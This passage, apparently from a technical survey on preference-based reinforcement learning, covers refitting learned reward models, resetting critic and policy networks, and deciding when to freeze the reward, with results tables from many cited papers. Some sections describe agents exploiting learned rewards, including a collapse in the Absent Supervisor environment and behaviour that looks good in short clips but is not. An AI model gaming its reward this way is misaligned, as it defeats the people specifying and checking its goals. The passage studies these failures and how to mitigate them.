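On Atari, Christiano and colleagues trained their reward model continuously on the latest 3,000 labels so that new labels, which may cover quite different behaviour, would keep enough influence as the total grew. The gain is modest, because 100 new labels make up 3.3% of a 3,000-label window, compared with 1.8% of all 5,500 labels.

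If the labels had followed the planned schedule, the window would have filled after about 12 million of the 50 million frames, and the last of the 500 labels from the random policy would have dropped out at about 16 million. But labelling slowed so much that the final window still reached back to about frame 8 million. The researchers did not report testing a different window, so the effect of this choice is unknown.

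For the running robot, a window would eventually delete the misleading label that favours shuffling over running. That alone wouldn't raise the score for running, because a reward model that continues from its old parameters would need a new label to raise it. The window would also delete the early labels that rank shuffling above lying still, and no new labels would replace them because the robot no longer lies still. A program can give new labels more influence without this loss by keeping every label and sampling the new ones more often during training.

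In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) argue against uniform forgetting in a related problem. Their program picks one of several language-model responses for a user and receives only the user's rating of that response. Users' tastes often change only in part. For example, someone may start to want longer answers but still care just as much about accuracy. A sliding window then discards good information about accuracy along with outdated information about length.

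PEARL keeps a matrix $A^{-1}$ that represents its uncertainty in each direction of a feature space. Every rating reduces the uncertainty in the direction of the chosen response's features, $g$. If the rating $r$ differs from the predicted rating $\mu$ by more than that user's running average error, and this average is not already very small, the program restores some uncertainty in the same direction:

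$$A^{-1} \leftarrow A^{-1} + \eta\,(r-\mu)^2\, g g^{\top}$$

Here $\eta$ controls how much uncertainty returns, and a cap keeps that uncertainty from exceeding its level before any data arrived. The program then explores more where its prediction failed, and its uncertainty stays low elsewhere.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested PEARL on data from 1,500 users and 21 language models, with simulated reversals of some users' preferences. At moderate levels of change, PEARL beat methods that used sliding windows or gradual discounting by 3 to 10 points on a 100-point scale. It also beat a learner that never explored deliberately by 4.0 points, but the two did about equally well when preferences were stable.

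This is only indirect evidence about refitting a reward for a robot. PEARL receives numerical ratings while it runs, and these expose a wrong prediction more directly than comparisons do. It also retrains its network on recent observations, so its selective forgetting applies to confidence rather than to stored labels. The preferences in the experiment also changed, whereas a robot's labeller usually wants the same thing throughout. If the labeller's preferences stay the same, the old labels are as valid as when they were collected, which is a stronger reason to keep them than any in the PEARL experiments.

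### Refitting one region at a time

The tree-structured reward that Bewley and Lecue use makes a refit easy to follow. The tree is divided into regions by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the robot's height is at least some threshold. A refit can change both the reward components and the boundaries between regions.

When the agent was learning during labelling, they refitted the reward after each label batch, which came every 10 episodes. More frequent refits brought no measurable benefit. When a scripted labeller judged a fixed set of recordings, they refitted after every 60 labels. Each refit has four steps:

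1. Score the trajectories. The program gives each labelled trajectory $i$ a score $\mu_i$, choosing the scores by least squares so that their differences match the labels as closely as possible.
2. Turn the scores into components. Each region's component is an average over the trajectories that passed through it.
3. Split regions. The program repeatedly makes the split that most improves the fit to the scores, until there are 100 regions.
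4. Merge regions. It undoes the splits one at a time, latest first, and keeps the version with the lowest labelling loss plus a penalty of 0.01 per region.

In step 1, a clear preference counts as a 90% chance that the chosen trajectory is better. The method uses a normal curve in place of the Bradley–Terry formula, so 90% corresponds to a score difference of 1.28. If trajectory 1 beats 2 and 3, and 2 beats 3, the three differences cannot all be 1.28, so the method uses the least-squares fit, which gives the trajectories scores of 0.85, 0 and −0.85.

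In step 2, the mean reward for region $x$ is

$$r_x = \frac{\sum_i \frac{N_{xi}}{T}\,\mu_i}{\sum_i N_{xi}}$$

where $N_{xi}$ is the number of steps that trajectory $i$ spends in the region and $T$ is the length of each trajectory. The formula divides a trajectory's score equally among its steps, because the labels don't show which steps earned it.

For example, take two 10-step trajectories. The first spends 8 steps in region 1 and 2 in region 2, and scores +1. The second spends 2 steps in region 1 and 8 in region 2, and scores −1. The components are

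$$r_1 = \frac{0.8(1) + 0.2(-1)}{8+2} = 0.06 \qquad r_2 = \frac{0.2(1) + 0.8(-1)}{2+8} = -0.06$$

New labels now add a third trajectory, which spends all 10 steps in region 2 and scores +2. In practice the program would estimate every score again, but suppose the first two stay fixed. Region 1 keeps its reward of 0.06, while region 2 becomes

$$r_2 = \frac{0.2(1) + 0.8(-1) + 1(2)}{2+8+10} = \frac{1.4}{20} = 0.07$$

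One trajectory has reversed the ranking of the regions. That may be a useful correction if the agent had been avoiding region 2 because of an early penalty. However, the new components give the first trajectory a total of 0.62 and the second 0.68, although the first has the higher score. A single value for region 2 cannot fit all three trajectories.

Step 3 can resolve this. The program measures the misfit in a region with the residual sum of squares,

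$$\mathrm{RSS}_x = \sum_i N_{xi}\left(\frac{\mu_i}{T} - r_x\right)^2$$

which is 0.402 for region 2. Suppose a threshold separates the part that the first two trajectories visited from the part that the third visited. After a split there, the first part has a reward of −0.06 and the second 0.20, and their combined RSS is 0.064. The first two trajectories now have totals of 0.36 and −0.36, in the right order, and the third has 2.00. The agent has a reason to seek out the good part of region 2 without returning to the bad part.

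Boundaries moved similarly when Bewley and Lecue trained an agent to find food in a small maze, using a scripted labeller. The refit for the fourth batch merged four regions into one. Between the eighth and tenth batches, the program split a region, merged the parts again and then split the region at a different threshold. The final high-reward region started at 7.95 horizontally and 8.06 vertically, almost exactly where the food area started (8 in both directions). Another region kept the same boundaries from the second batch on, while its mean rose slightly and its variance shrank as labels accumulated.

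Giving every step equal credit can also produce a misleading reward. With labels from 62 people on a fixed set of recordings, the method put a large positive reward on the whole upper third of the same maze. The agent learned to get there but had no incentive to continue to the food. Bewley and Lecue suggest that most recorded trajectories that reached the upper third also reached the food, so averaging could not distinguish reaching the area from reaching the food. The refit needs trajectories that enter the area but stop before the food, along with labels that rate them lower.

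They chose the simple average after trying more elaborate methods. Fitting all the components together by least squares gave extreme rewards to regions that only an especially good or bad trajectory had visited, even for a single step. When they gave whole trajectories Bradley–Terry scores, most scores were near zero and a few were several orders of magnitude larger, and one wrong label could reorder many of them. However, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues later used Bradley–Terry scores in *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022), rescaled them to a fixed spread, and found that the choice made little difference.

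### Continuing or starting again

Bewley and Lecue start each refit from the existing tree. Merging undoes the latest splits first, so a poor first split can shape the reward for a long time.

Bewley and colleagues found that growing the reward tree from its current state caused "lock-in to poor initial solutions", so they grew a new tree from all the labels at every update. The tree's rules still tended to stabilize, because each new label changes a large collection less than a small one. Regrowing the tree can therefore remove an early mistake without making the reward unstable throughout training.

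This is the most direct evidence for refitting from scratch, but it comes from trees. A neural network has no first split to preserve, and gradient descent can change all its parameters. Tien and colleagues' follow-up experiment with the robot arm, described earlier, only continued training from the old parameters, so it doesn't compare the two methods. For networks, the practical test is to refit both from scratch and from the old parameters on the same labels, then compare accuracy on a held-out set. This takes more computation, but the only extra labels it needs are the held-out ones.

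After a large change in the reward, the critic and policy also need retraining because they still reflect the old reward (the next section covers resetting them). Bewley and colleagues reduced this retraining with an agent that learns to predict how its actions affect the environment and plans with the latest reward. Those predictions stay valid after a refit, so the agent has less to relearn. The researchers argue that this lowers the risk of premature convergence. In their aircraft-handling tasks, the agent needed several orders of magnitude fewer training steps than soft actor-critic. The method doesn't help the agent discover behaviour that the new reward still scores too low.

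### Adding a correction to an earlier reward

Instead of changing an earlier reward, a program can keep it fixed and learn what to add to it. *Residual Reward Models* uses

$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'\big(s,a,r^0(s,a)\big)$$

where $r^0$ is the earlier reward, or prior, and $r'$ is a neural network that learns a correction from comparisons. The prior can be a hand-written formula, code from a language model or a reward learned from demonstrations.

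The main argument for this design comes from the reward model mentioned earlier, whose gradient fell to near zero when training switched from demonstrations to preferences. That model was first trained on 50 demonstrations of a button-pressing task, and after the switch the agent's success rate levelled off at 20%. When the same demonstration reward was kept as a fixed prior and a learned correction was added to it, the success rate reached 100%.

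The researchers blame the change of loss function, which altered the size and direction of the gradients. PEBBLE uses the same preference loss throughout, so this experiment does not show that its refits stall. A small gradient can also mean that the reward model already fits the labels, but a model that predicts the new labels poorly and still barely changes is a bad sign.

The prior also made learning more robust to wrong labels. The table shows final success rates on the button task. The "noisy choice" labeller follows the Bradley–Terry formula and makes most of its mistakes on close comparisons. In the other two columns, a fixed share of all labels is wrong.

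| Reward | Noisy choice | 10% wrong | 15% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 71.8% | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Hand-written prior plus correction | 98.5% | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| Language-model prior plus correction | 94.9% | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Demonstration prior plus correction | 86.6% | 46.5% | 28.8% |

The first column uses PEBBLE with 300,000 training steps and the others use MRN with 500,000, so only comparisons within a column are fair. Agents with the prior also have information that the preference-only agents lack. In a separate test on the button and door-unlocking tasks, agents trained on a prior alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, while those with a correction reached 100%.

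The method can work even when the prior is wrong. When the researchers reversed the sign of the hand-written reward, so that it penalised progress, the agent still reached 100% on the button task. The correction network receives the prior's value as an input, so it can learn that low values go with preferred behaviour. The combined reward predicted nearly all preferences correctly within 50,000 steps, after roughly 500 labels. On the door-unlocking task, however, the agent learned more slowly with the reversed prior than with PEBBLE.

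This correction can fix only errors up to a certain size. The network's output lies between −1 and 1 at each step, so it can change the difference in reward between two steps by at most 2. If the prior scored running 3 below shuffling at every step, running would stay at least 1 below, regardless of the labels. The program shrinks priors whose values vary widely, which makes such an error less likely.

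*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* also keeps an original, hand-written reward and refits a correction, $g$, to all the labels so far. It adds two penalties to the usual preference loss:

$$L = L_{\text{pref}}(r^0+g) + \lambda_1\, \underset{\text{right}}{\mathrm{mean}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2\, \underset{\text{wrong}}{\mathrm{mean}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\big]$$

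Here $g(\tau)$ is the total correction over trajectory $\tau$. The first penalty applies to pairs that the original reward ranks correctly and discourages changing the reward of either trajectory. The second applies to pairs that it ranks wrongly and discourages changing the reward of the preferred trajectory. Suppose the original reward gives one trajectory 5 and another 2, but the labeller prefers the second. The program could correct the ranking by raising the second trajectory's reward or lowering the first's, and the penalty is smaller for lowering the first's.

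This suits a reward that overrates bad behaviour, which is the usual problem in reward hacking. On benchmarks for that problem, the method did substantially better than fitting a correction with the ordinary preference loss, the approach used in *Residual Reward Models*. Part of the gain came from comparing the agent with a reference policy.

The running robot has the opposite problem, because its reward underrates running. A label that favours running over shuffling should raise the reward for running, but the second penalty pushes the program to lower the reward for shuffling instead. If the reward for shuffling falls below zero while the reward for running stays at −1, lying still becomes the best choice. Labels that rank shuffling above lying still would counteract this. The researchers also reduce both penalties over successive refits so that the labels can eventually outweigh them.

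Both papers start from a reward that existed before the first label, and neither tests a correction on top of a reward the agent has just learned from preferences. They are therefore better evidence for how to use prior knowledge than for how to recover a run that has already stalled.

### Avoiding overfitting to a few labels

A refit can overfit the labels, whichever starting point it uses. To limit this, Christiano and colleagues held out about 37% of the labels and penalized large network weights, much as Ibarz and colleagues did later. Christiano's group adjusted the penalty to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss, weakening it when the two losses were too close. With only 100 labels, though, the held-out set has about 37, so its loss is noisy.

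Bai and colleagues change the labels themselves in STAR. Ordinary cross-entropy treats the labeller's choice as certain, so for a pair with a consistent answer the loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows. STAR replaces a label of 1 with $1-\varepsilon$ and a label of 0 with $\varepsilon$. The loss for such a pair is then lowest at a finite gap,

$$\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The limit on the gap is 4.6 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 2.2 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The 0.95 cap on predicted probabilities in Christiano and colleagues' method sets no such limit, because a larger gap still brings the prediction closer to the cap.

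A limit on the gap may also delay premature convergence. As the robot example showed, scaling up all the learned rewards has the same effect on a softmax policy as lowering the temperature. If a policy at temperature 1 chooses between two behaviours whose scores differ by STAR's preferred gap, it picks the lower-scoring one with probability $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that behaviour would appear in about 20 of the 200 segments in a 100-query batch, so the labeller could still correct a mistake. This is a calculation for a simple case, and Bai and colleagues did not test it.

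They did test smoothed labels with and without STAR's other component, the restraint on the policy described earlier.

| Task | Neither | Smoothed labels only | Policy restraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a window, success | 10% | 41% | 50% | 65% |
| Sweeping into a hole, success | 42% | 51% | 60% | 81% |

Smoothing helped on both tasks, with or without the policy restraint, as it did on cheetah running. Across six tasks with between 100 and 4,000 labels, the full method averaged 94% of the score of an agent trained on the true reward, compared with 70% for MRN and 53% for PEBBLE. These averages reflect smoothing and the policy restraint together, so the table better shows what smoothing contributes.

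Too much smoothing distorts the reward. With five labels for running and one for shuffling, the best-fitting gap is 1.6 without smoothing, but $\varepsilon = 0.1$ reduces it to 1.2, further from the true gap of 2. Bai and colleagues found that a larger $\varepsilon$ worked better on tasks with few labels and a smaller one on tasks with many, presumably because overfitting lessens as labels accumulate. A program that refits repeatedly could therefore start with a large $\varepsilon$ and lower it after each batch.

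## Resetting networks: which ones, how often and on what trigger

After a refit, the critic and policy still reflect the old reward. Further training may correct them, or the program can reset some of the networks and retrain them on the stored data. A reset erases a network's useful learning along with its errors, and a network that the program did not reset can reintroduce those errors.

### What each reset erases

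In a preference-based agent, the reward model learns from the labels, the critic learns from the reward model's predictions, and the policy learns from the critic.

| Network reset | What the agent loses | What can restore the old error |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | The learned reward | Misleading labels |
| Critic | Its estimates of long-run reward | The reward model, or old rewards in the buffer |
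| Policy | Its behaviour | The critic |

If the program resets only the policy of a robot learning to run, for example, the critic still ranks shuffling above running, and the new policy soon shuffles again.

Correcting only the reward model can leave an old error in the critic for a long time. Suppose a robot has learned to lie still because the reward model gave it 1 per step for doing so. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the critic values lying still at 100. A refit then lowers the reward to its correct value of 0, and the program relabels the buffer. The critic's next target for lying still is

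$$0 + 0.99 \times 100 = 99$$

because the target includes the critic's own estimate for the next state, in which the robot is still on the floor. Each round of updates removes only 1% of the error. If getting up is worth 50, the estimate for lying still takes 69 rounds to fall below it, and a real critic takes longer because each update moves it only part of the way to its target. A newly reset critic starts near zero and doesn't have this error to unlearn.

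Soft actor-critic also keeps a target network, a slowly changing copy of the critic that supplies the next-state estimate. Resetting only the critic would train it towards the copy's old estimates, so Nikishin and colleagues reset both.

A new critic can also damage a good policy, as RIME showed for the switch from exploration to the learned reward. Training the critic on the relabelled buffer before using it to update the policy might prevent this. Nikishin and colleagues suggest similar training on stored data to soften a reset's effects, but they did not test it.

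### Resets when the reward is known

The best evidence on resets comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent receives the true reward and a reset only has to repair the networks. Nikishin and colleagues reset the networks at fixed intervals in three algorithms and kept the replay buffer throughout. Soft actor-critic (SAC) learned from measurements such as joint positions, DrQ learned to control simulated robots from images, and SPR learned to play Atari games.

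| Algorithm | Tasks | Layers reset | Steps between resets | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 10 | All | 200,000 | 501 (389–609) | 656 (549–753) |
| DrQ | 19 | Last 3 of 7 | 200,000 | 569 (475–662) | 762 (704–815) |
| SPR | 26 | Last of 5 | 20,000 | 0.380 (0.36–0.39) | 0.478 (0.46–0.51) |

The scores are interquartile means (averages of the middle half of the results), with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. For SPR, 0 is random play and 1 is a human player's score. SPR's ordinary mean rose much more, from 0.578 to 0.911, but over half of that increase came from one game, Up N Down. On Pong, resets lowered the agent's score from 2.1 to −9.0.

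These scores use the best settings for each method, with and without resets. The benefit depends heavily on how often the algorithm updates its networks, as these scores for SAC show:

| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

At one update per step, the lowest rate in the table, resets lowered the average score, although the confidence intervals overlap. Resets might also lower scores in preference-based learning, because the training loop in *Residual Reward Models*, which builds on PEBBLE, updates the agent once per step. A plausible explanation is that an agent updated less often has less overfitting to remove and relearns more slowly. In the 200,000 steps between resets, an agent makes 200,000 updates at one per step and 6.4 million at 32 per step.

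Performance drops sharply after each reset. On cheetah running, where the ordinary agent already did well, the agent recovered within a few thousand steps but gained little. On a hopping task and a humanoid running task, it then exceeded its earlier performance. These agents made 32 updates per step, so 3,000 steps of recovery would include 96,000 updates. If recovery depends mainly on the number of updates, an agent making one update per step would need 96,000 steps to recover.

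Keeping the replay buffer is essential to a quick recovery after a reset. When Nikishin and colleagues also emptied DrQ's buffer at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch every time. A preference-based agent should also keep its labels, since collecting them again would take people's time as well as computation.

Resetting the optimiser's running averages had almost no effect. Returning the layers to the random values they had at the start of training worked about as well as drawing new ones, so an unlucky starting point was not the problem. Two standard ways of preventing overfitting did not replace resets. SAC's score fell from 501 to 412 with a penalty on large weights, and to 219 with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training.

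The first reset usually brought the largest improvement. On some tasks it was enough, but on others the agent needed more resets to do as well. The researchers recommend an interval that gives 3 to 10 resets over training, and suggest starting by resetting the last one to three layers.

### Finding the network that needs a reset

Nikishin and colleagues tried resetting DrQ's networks separately and all together. Resetting the critic had the largest effect on most tasks, but resetting all the networks was the most reliable choice. The critic may matter more in DrQ than elsewhere because the layers that process images learn only from the critic's errors.

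Resetting the critic and policy can make other algorithms perform worse. *Mind the Model, Not the Agent* tested resets on MBPO, which trains a world model on real experience and then trains the policy and critic largely on experience the model generates. On the one-legged Hopper, resetting the policy and critic every 20,000 steps made MBPO worse, although similar resets had helped SAC on the same task.

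The researchers then changed how often each part of MBPO trained. Updating the world model five or ten times as often as usual clearly reduced performance. The policy and critic could take 40 updates per step without harm, and performance began to decline only at 80. The researchers argue that the policy and critic are less likely to overfit because they train on plentiful, slightly noisy generated data, while the world model has a limited amount of real experience to learn from.

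Resetting the last two layers of the world model every 20,000 steps improved performance on three of four tasks, and the world model also fitted recent experience better late in training. But the researchers updated the world model ten times as often as usual in these tests, which made overfitting more likely.

A reward model is in a similar position to MBPO's world model. It may train on a few hundred labels, while the critic trains on hundreds of thousands of steps, so the reward model is more likely to overfit to early data. The critic could overfit too, because in PEBBLE and similar systems it learns from repeated passes over real experience. The comparison from the previous section can help decide whether to reset the reward model. If a reward model trained from scratch on the same labels predicts held-out labels no better than the old one, a reset is unlikely to help.

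### Resetting a reward model together with its critic

PoLiCER, the method in *Policy Likelihood-based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset* (ICLR 2026), applies resets to a learned reward.

Like QPA, PoLiCER asks about the agent's current behaviour. It chooses queries by their likelihood under the current policy. However, the researchers argue that these queries alone make the labeller's guidance too local. The model then tends to overfit early feedback, which leads to overestimation.

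To counter this, PoLiCER selectively resets the reward estimator and its associated Q-function (the critic), using the critic's outputs to guide the resets. Resetting both makes sense because a new critic trained on the old reward estimator would learn its errors, and an old critic would keep steering the policy according to the old reward.

PoLiCER consistently outperformed existing preference-based methods on a range of walking and robot-arm tasks. These comparisons tested its queries and resets together, so they don't show how much the resets contributed.

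The reset addresses overfitting, so it would not make up for the running robot's missing labels. PoLiCER's resets should help most if the stored labels already contain the right answer and the old reward model has failed to learn it.

### Resetting by steps, by queries or on a trigger

A program can reset networks after a fixed number of steps, after a fixed number of queries, or when a measurement suggests a problem. The step count indicates how much the critic and policy have trained, and the query count indicates how much new information the reward model has received.

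If labels arrive at a constant rate, converting between the two is simple. With $m$ queries every $K$ steps, a reset every $n$ queries comes every

$$\frac{n}{m}\,K$$

steps. The robot-arm experiments in *Residual Reward Models* normally used 50 queries every 5,000 steps, for a total of 5,000 queries over 500,000 steps. A reset every 1,000 queries would therefore come after every 20 batches, or every 100,000 steps. That gives four resets during training and a fifth just as it ends, which the program should skip because the agent would have no time to recover.

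The researchers also tried smaller and less frequent batches. Under those schedules, the same rule of 1,000 queries would produce very different intervals:

| Queries per batch | Steps between batches | Total queries in 500,000 steps | Steps between resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 200,000 |
| 50 | 20,000 | 1,250 | 400,000 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 500,000 |
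| 5 | 5,000 | 500 | No reset |

Their experiment with human labellers had a budget of 400 queries, so a rule of resetting every 1,000 queries would never have caused a reset. An interval chosen in a simulation with plentiful labels may therefore be too long when people provide the labels.

The conversion also changes if the labelling rate does. If 5,000 labels followed the falling schedule that Christiano and colleagues planned for Atari, resets every 1,000 labels would come at about 3, 8, 16 and 29 million frames. If 600 labels were spread over 200 trajectories in Bewley and Lecue's growing batches, with a reset every 200 labels, the first reset would come after 120 trajectories and the second only 50 trajectories later.

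Even when labels arrive at a constant rate, equally spaced resets of the reward model bring diminishing returns. With a reset every 1,000 labels, half of the labels are new at the 2,000-label reset, but only a fifth are new at the 5,000-label reset. A designer could instead reset whenever the number of labels doubles, for example at 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000, so that half are new each time. This schedule is based only on arithmetic and has no experimental support.

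The closest example of a reset by query count comes from Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *DAPPER*, who train a new policy from scratch after every 10 queries. They argue that a policy which keeps training from its old parameters tends to repeat its old behaviour, leaving the labeller with pairs that are too similar to judge. DAPPER stores each finished policy and asks the labeller to compare the newest one with an earlier one. It also trains a network to predict whether a person could tell two policies apart. The reward for the new policy is

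$$0.4\,R^H + 0.6\,R^D$$

where $R^H$ is the reward learned from preferences and $R^D$ is a bonus for behaviour that the network expects a person to be able to distinguish from earlier policies.

The researchers tested DAPPER on a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk with its body at a particular height and angle. A scripted labeller compared two policies and answered only if they differed by more than a threshold. To set realistic thresholds, the researchers had asked five people to judge 105 pairs of videos. They could not decide on about 60% of the most similar pairs. At the highest threshold, DAPPER needed the fewest queries to reach the target. Without the bonus, it needed over three times as many. A method that compared clips from a single, continuously trained policy did not reach the target within 2,000 queries.

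New policies alone were therefore not enough to get DAPPER's full benefit, possibly because Kadokawa and colleagues train each policy until it converges before they make any queries. By then, a new policy trained on the running robot's faulty reward would have gone back to shuffling, unless the bonus pushed it towards something else.

DAPPER also needs a lot of computation. Collecting 100 labels takes 10 complete training runs, and 2,000 labels take 200. This is practical in a simulator that runs 128 robots in parallel, but hardly practical on a real robot. The policies learn only from fresh experience, so DAPPER doesn't use a replay buffer to speed up recovery.

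Kadokawa and colleagues did not vary their reset interval of 10 queries, and there appears to be no experiment that changes only the interval while keeping the label schedule and the number of updates the same. Resetting every 1,000 queries is therefore a guess, even if it gives the recommended 3 to 10 resets per run.

Resetting on a trigger removes the need to choose an interval and could spare a healthy agent the repeated drops in performance. Nikishin and colleagues suggested basing resets on feedback from the learning system as future work, and PoLiCER's use of critic outputs is a step toward this. A simple trigger could compare critic estimates with observed returns, as described in the section on diagnosis. For example, the program might reset the critic if its estimates were more than 25% too high in three successive checks. Requiring several checks would help avoid a reset just after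 a refit, when a gap is normal.

The designer still has to choose the threshold, and a trigger can miss the most serious failure. The stuck robot's critic can exactly predict the return from shuffling, so a trigger based on overestimation would never fire. A fixed schedule would at least reset this robot's networks, and the new policy might briefly try running.

Resetting the policy shortly before a batch of queries gives the labeller a better chance of seeing that attempt at running. If batches are 5,000 steps apart and the agent recovers from a reset within a few thousand steps, a policy reset just after one batch has time to settle on shuffling again before the next. If the queries also show only the latest behaviour, they won't include the attempt.

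### Forgetting a little at a time

A program can also reset a network partially, by mixing its old parameters with random values. *Mind the Model, Not the Agent* tested this on DreamerV2, another algorithm with a world model. Every 200,000 steps, each parameter in one layer was set to 20% of its old value plus 80% of a random value. On 20 control tasks, the interquartile mean rose only from 762 to 783, with overlapping confidence intervals.

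Falzari and Sabatelli use much smaller and more frequent changes. Their method, Fisher-guided selective forgetting, adds noise to the network's parameters $w$ after every 10 updates:

$$w \leftarrow w + (\lambda\sigma^2)^{1/4} F^{-1/4}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise, $\lambda$ controls the amount of forgetting and $\sigma^2$ represents uncertainty. $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the network's output is to its parameters on the current batch of experience. If each parameter is treated separately, a parameter 10,000 times as sensitive as another receives a tenth as much noise.

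The formula comes from machine unlearning, where the goal is to remove the influence of particular data from a trained network. Falzari and Sabatelli treat the current batch as the data to keep and earlier experience as the data to forget. But the batch comes from the replay buffer, which may still contain early experience. The formula also doesn't identify which parameters came from the start of training.

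They compared their method with ordinary SAC and with SAC plus resets every 200,000 steps. All the agents received the true reward. The table shows average returns over five runs.

| Task | Ordinary SAC | Resets | Fisher-guided forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 69 | 92 | 137 |
| Quadruped | 583 | 689 | 873 |
| Cheetah | 804 | 542 | 839 |
| Reacher | 941 | 900 | 959 |
| Swimmer | 325 | 284 | 326 |
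| Walker | 758 | 600 | 747 |
| Finger | 855 | 279 | 824 |
| Pendulum | 835 | 513 | 771 |
| Hopper | 267 | 150 | 148 |
| Acrobot | 145 | 4 | 6 |

Gradual forgetting clearly helped on the humanoid and quadruped tasks, made little difference on several others and did much worse than ordinary SAC on Hopper and Acrobot. Resets did worse than ordinary SAC on eight of the ten tasks. These agents used SAC's default settings, so the reset results agree with the lower score that Nikishin and colleagues found at one update per step.

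The size of the improvement is uncertain because the averages in the paper's discussion differ from those in its table. For the quadruped, the discussion gives 650 for ordinary SAC, 780 for resets and 850 for gradual forgetting. The order is the same in the table, but gradual forgetting beats resets by 184 points there and by 70 in the discussion.

Applying the noise only to the critic worked about as well on the two hardest tasks, scoring 138 on the humanoid and 873 on the quadruped. This supports the view that the critic suffers most from early overfitting. The amount of noise matters, though. When Falzari and Sabatelli increased $\lambda$ tenfold from their recommended value, the humanoid's score fell from 138 to about 1. Calculating the Fisher information added 10–20% to the training time. Plain random noise took less computation and did nearly as well on average, but its results varied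 more between runs.

In preference-based learning, gradual forgetting would avoid sudden drops in performance, so the labeller could keep comparing competent behaviour. But it would not produce the burst of varied behaviour that follows a full reset of the policy. That would be a disadvantage in cases like the running robot, where the labeller needs to see something the robot has stopped doing.

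## Deciding when to stop updating the reward

Refits and resets have to end at some point, because labels take people's time and the policy needs a period of steady training on the final reward. The usual way to end them is to freeze the reward model. Freezing it too early makes its mistakes permanent, while waiting too long uses extra labels and leaves the policy less time to learn from the final reward.

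### What freezing gains and risks

A frozen reward gives the critic a fixed target. In the earlier example of a robot that had learned to lie still, each round of updates removed only 1% of the critic's remaining error. At that rate, the error takes 459 rounds to shrink to a hundredth of its original size, and any refit before then moves the target again.

Freezing the reward also ends the labelling, which takes time and money. Bewley and Lecue allow about an hour of a person's time for 600 labels. For their 2017 Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost $36, while the computing for a run cost about $25. Sometimes the labellers leave before training ends. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), people score an agent in real time, the program converts the scores into preferences, and the agent continues training on the learned reward after the people have gone.

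If the reward model stops updating while the policy keeps training, the policy may reach behaviour that no label covers, and the model's scores for that behaviour may be wrong. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested this outside preference-based learning, using a reward model trained on numerical rewards that the agent can find ways to inflate. The researchers froze the reward model after an initial period of training and let the policy and critic continue training. Freezing worked where the model already captured the true reward. In the Absent Supervisor environment, where it did not, the agent exploited the reward model and its performance collapsed.

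Continued updates would not have helped in those experiments, because the reward model would have learned to predict the inflated rewards. Something similar could happen with human labels. Updating the reward corrects a mistake only if the labeller can see it, so if a policy finds behaviour that looks good in a short clip but isn't, more labels on those clips will strengthen the error.

### Collecting every label at the start

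Christiano and colleagues tested the most extreme form of early freezing in 2017, when they collected every label before training. A script gave the labels, and the total was about the same as for their full method:

| | Labels at the start | Labels during training | Runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics, full method | 175 | 525 | 5 |
| Robotics, all labels first | 700 | 0 | 5 |
| Atari, full method | 500 | 5,000 | 3 |
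| Atari, all labels first | 5,000 | 0 | 3 |

Agents that received all their labels at the start performed poorly. A reward model fitted only to early clips captures just part of the task, and maximising that part can produce strange behaviour.

The clearest example is the Pong agent mentioned earlier, which avoided losing points but did not score, and kept repeating the same sequence of moves. This is plausibly because an untrained player misses most balls and rarely scores. The early clips would then show many lost points and very few won points, so the reward model would learn from the labels mainly that missing the ball is bad. An endless volley maximizes that reward. It is also better than losing, so a reward model like this can look successful for a while.

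This experiment is good evidence that some labels must come after the policy has started to improve, but it doesn't show when new labels stop being useful.

Collecting all the labels before training can also work. In another experiment by Bewley and Lecue, a script labelled a fixed set of recordings before training began. The recordings were taken throughout the training of an agent that learned from the true reward, so they included both clumsy and skilled behaviour. New agents trained on the resulting frozen reward matched the original agent on two tasks and did slightly worse on two others. A reward can therefore be ready to freeze before the policy starts training, provided the labels already cover what the policy will later do. In practice, nobody has such recordings for a new task, so the agent has to produce the behaviour itself.

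### Freezing after 100 episodes

Bewley and Lecue also ran the most direct test of freezing a reward too soon. One person labelled an agent's behaviour while it trained on two tasks. In FoodLava, the small maze described earlier, the agent has to get away from a "lava" area and reach the food. In LunarLander, it has to land a spacecraft gently on a pad. On each task, the researchers did one run with the reward frozen after 100 episodes. After seeing the result, they did another run with the same budget of 600 labels but froze the reward later.

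| | FoodLava, early freeze | FoodLava, late freeze | LunarLander, early freeze | LunarLander, late freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes before freezing | 100 | 300 | 100 | 190 |
| Episodes after freezing | 300 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Labels by episode 100 | 600 | about 67 | 600 | about 167 |
| True reward after freezing | Gradually fell | No fall | Gradually fell | No fall |

The label counts at episode 100 follow from the researchers' formula for growing batches. The late-freeze runs used most of their labels after the early-freeze runs had used all of theirs.

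With the early freeze, both agents quickly scored high on the learned reward, so anyone watching only that score would have thought training had gone well. In the maze, the region of highest reward extended past the edges of the food, so the agent learned to head for the food but sometimes stopped just short of it. In LunarLander, the reward ignored vertical speed near the ground, so the agent kept descending fast and crashed.

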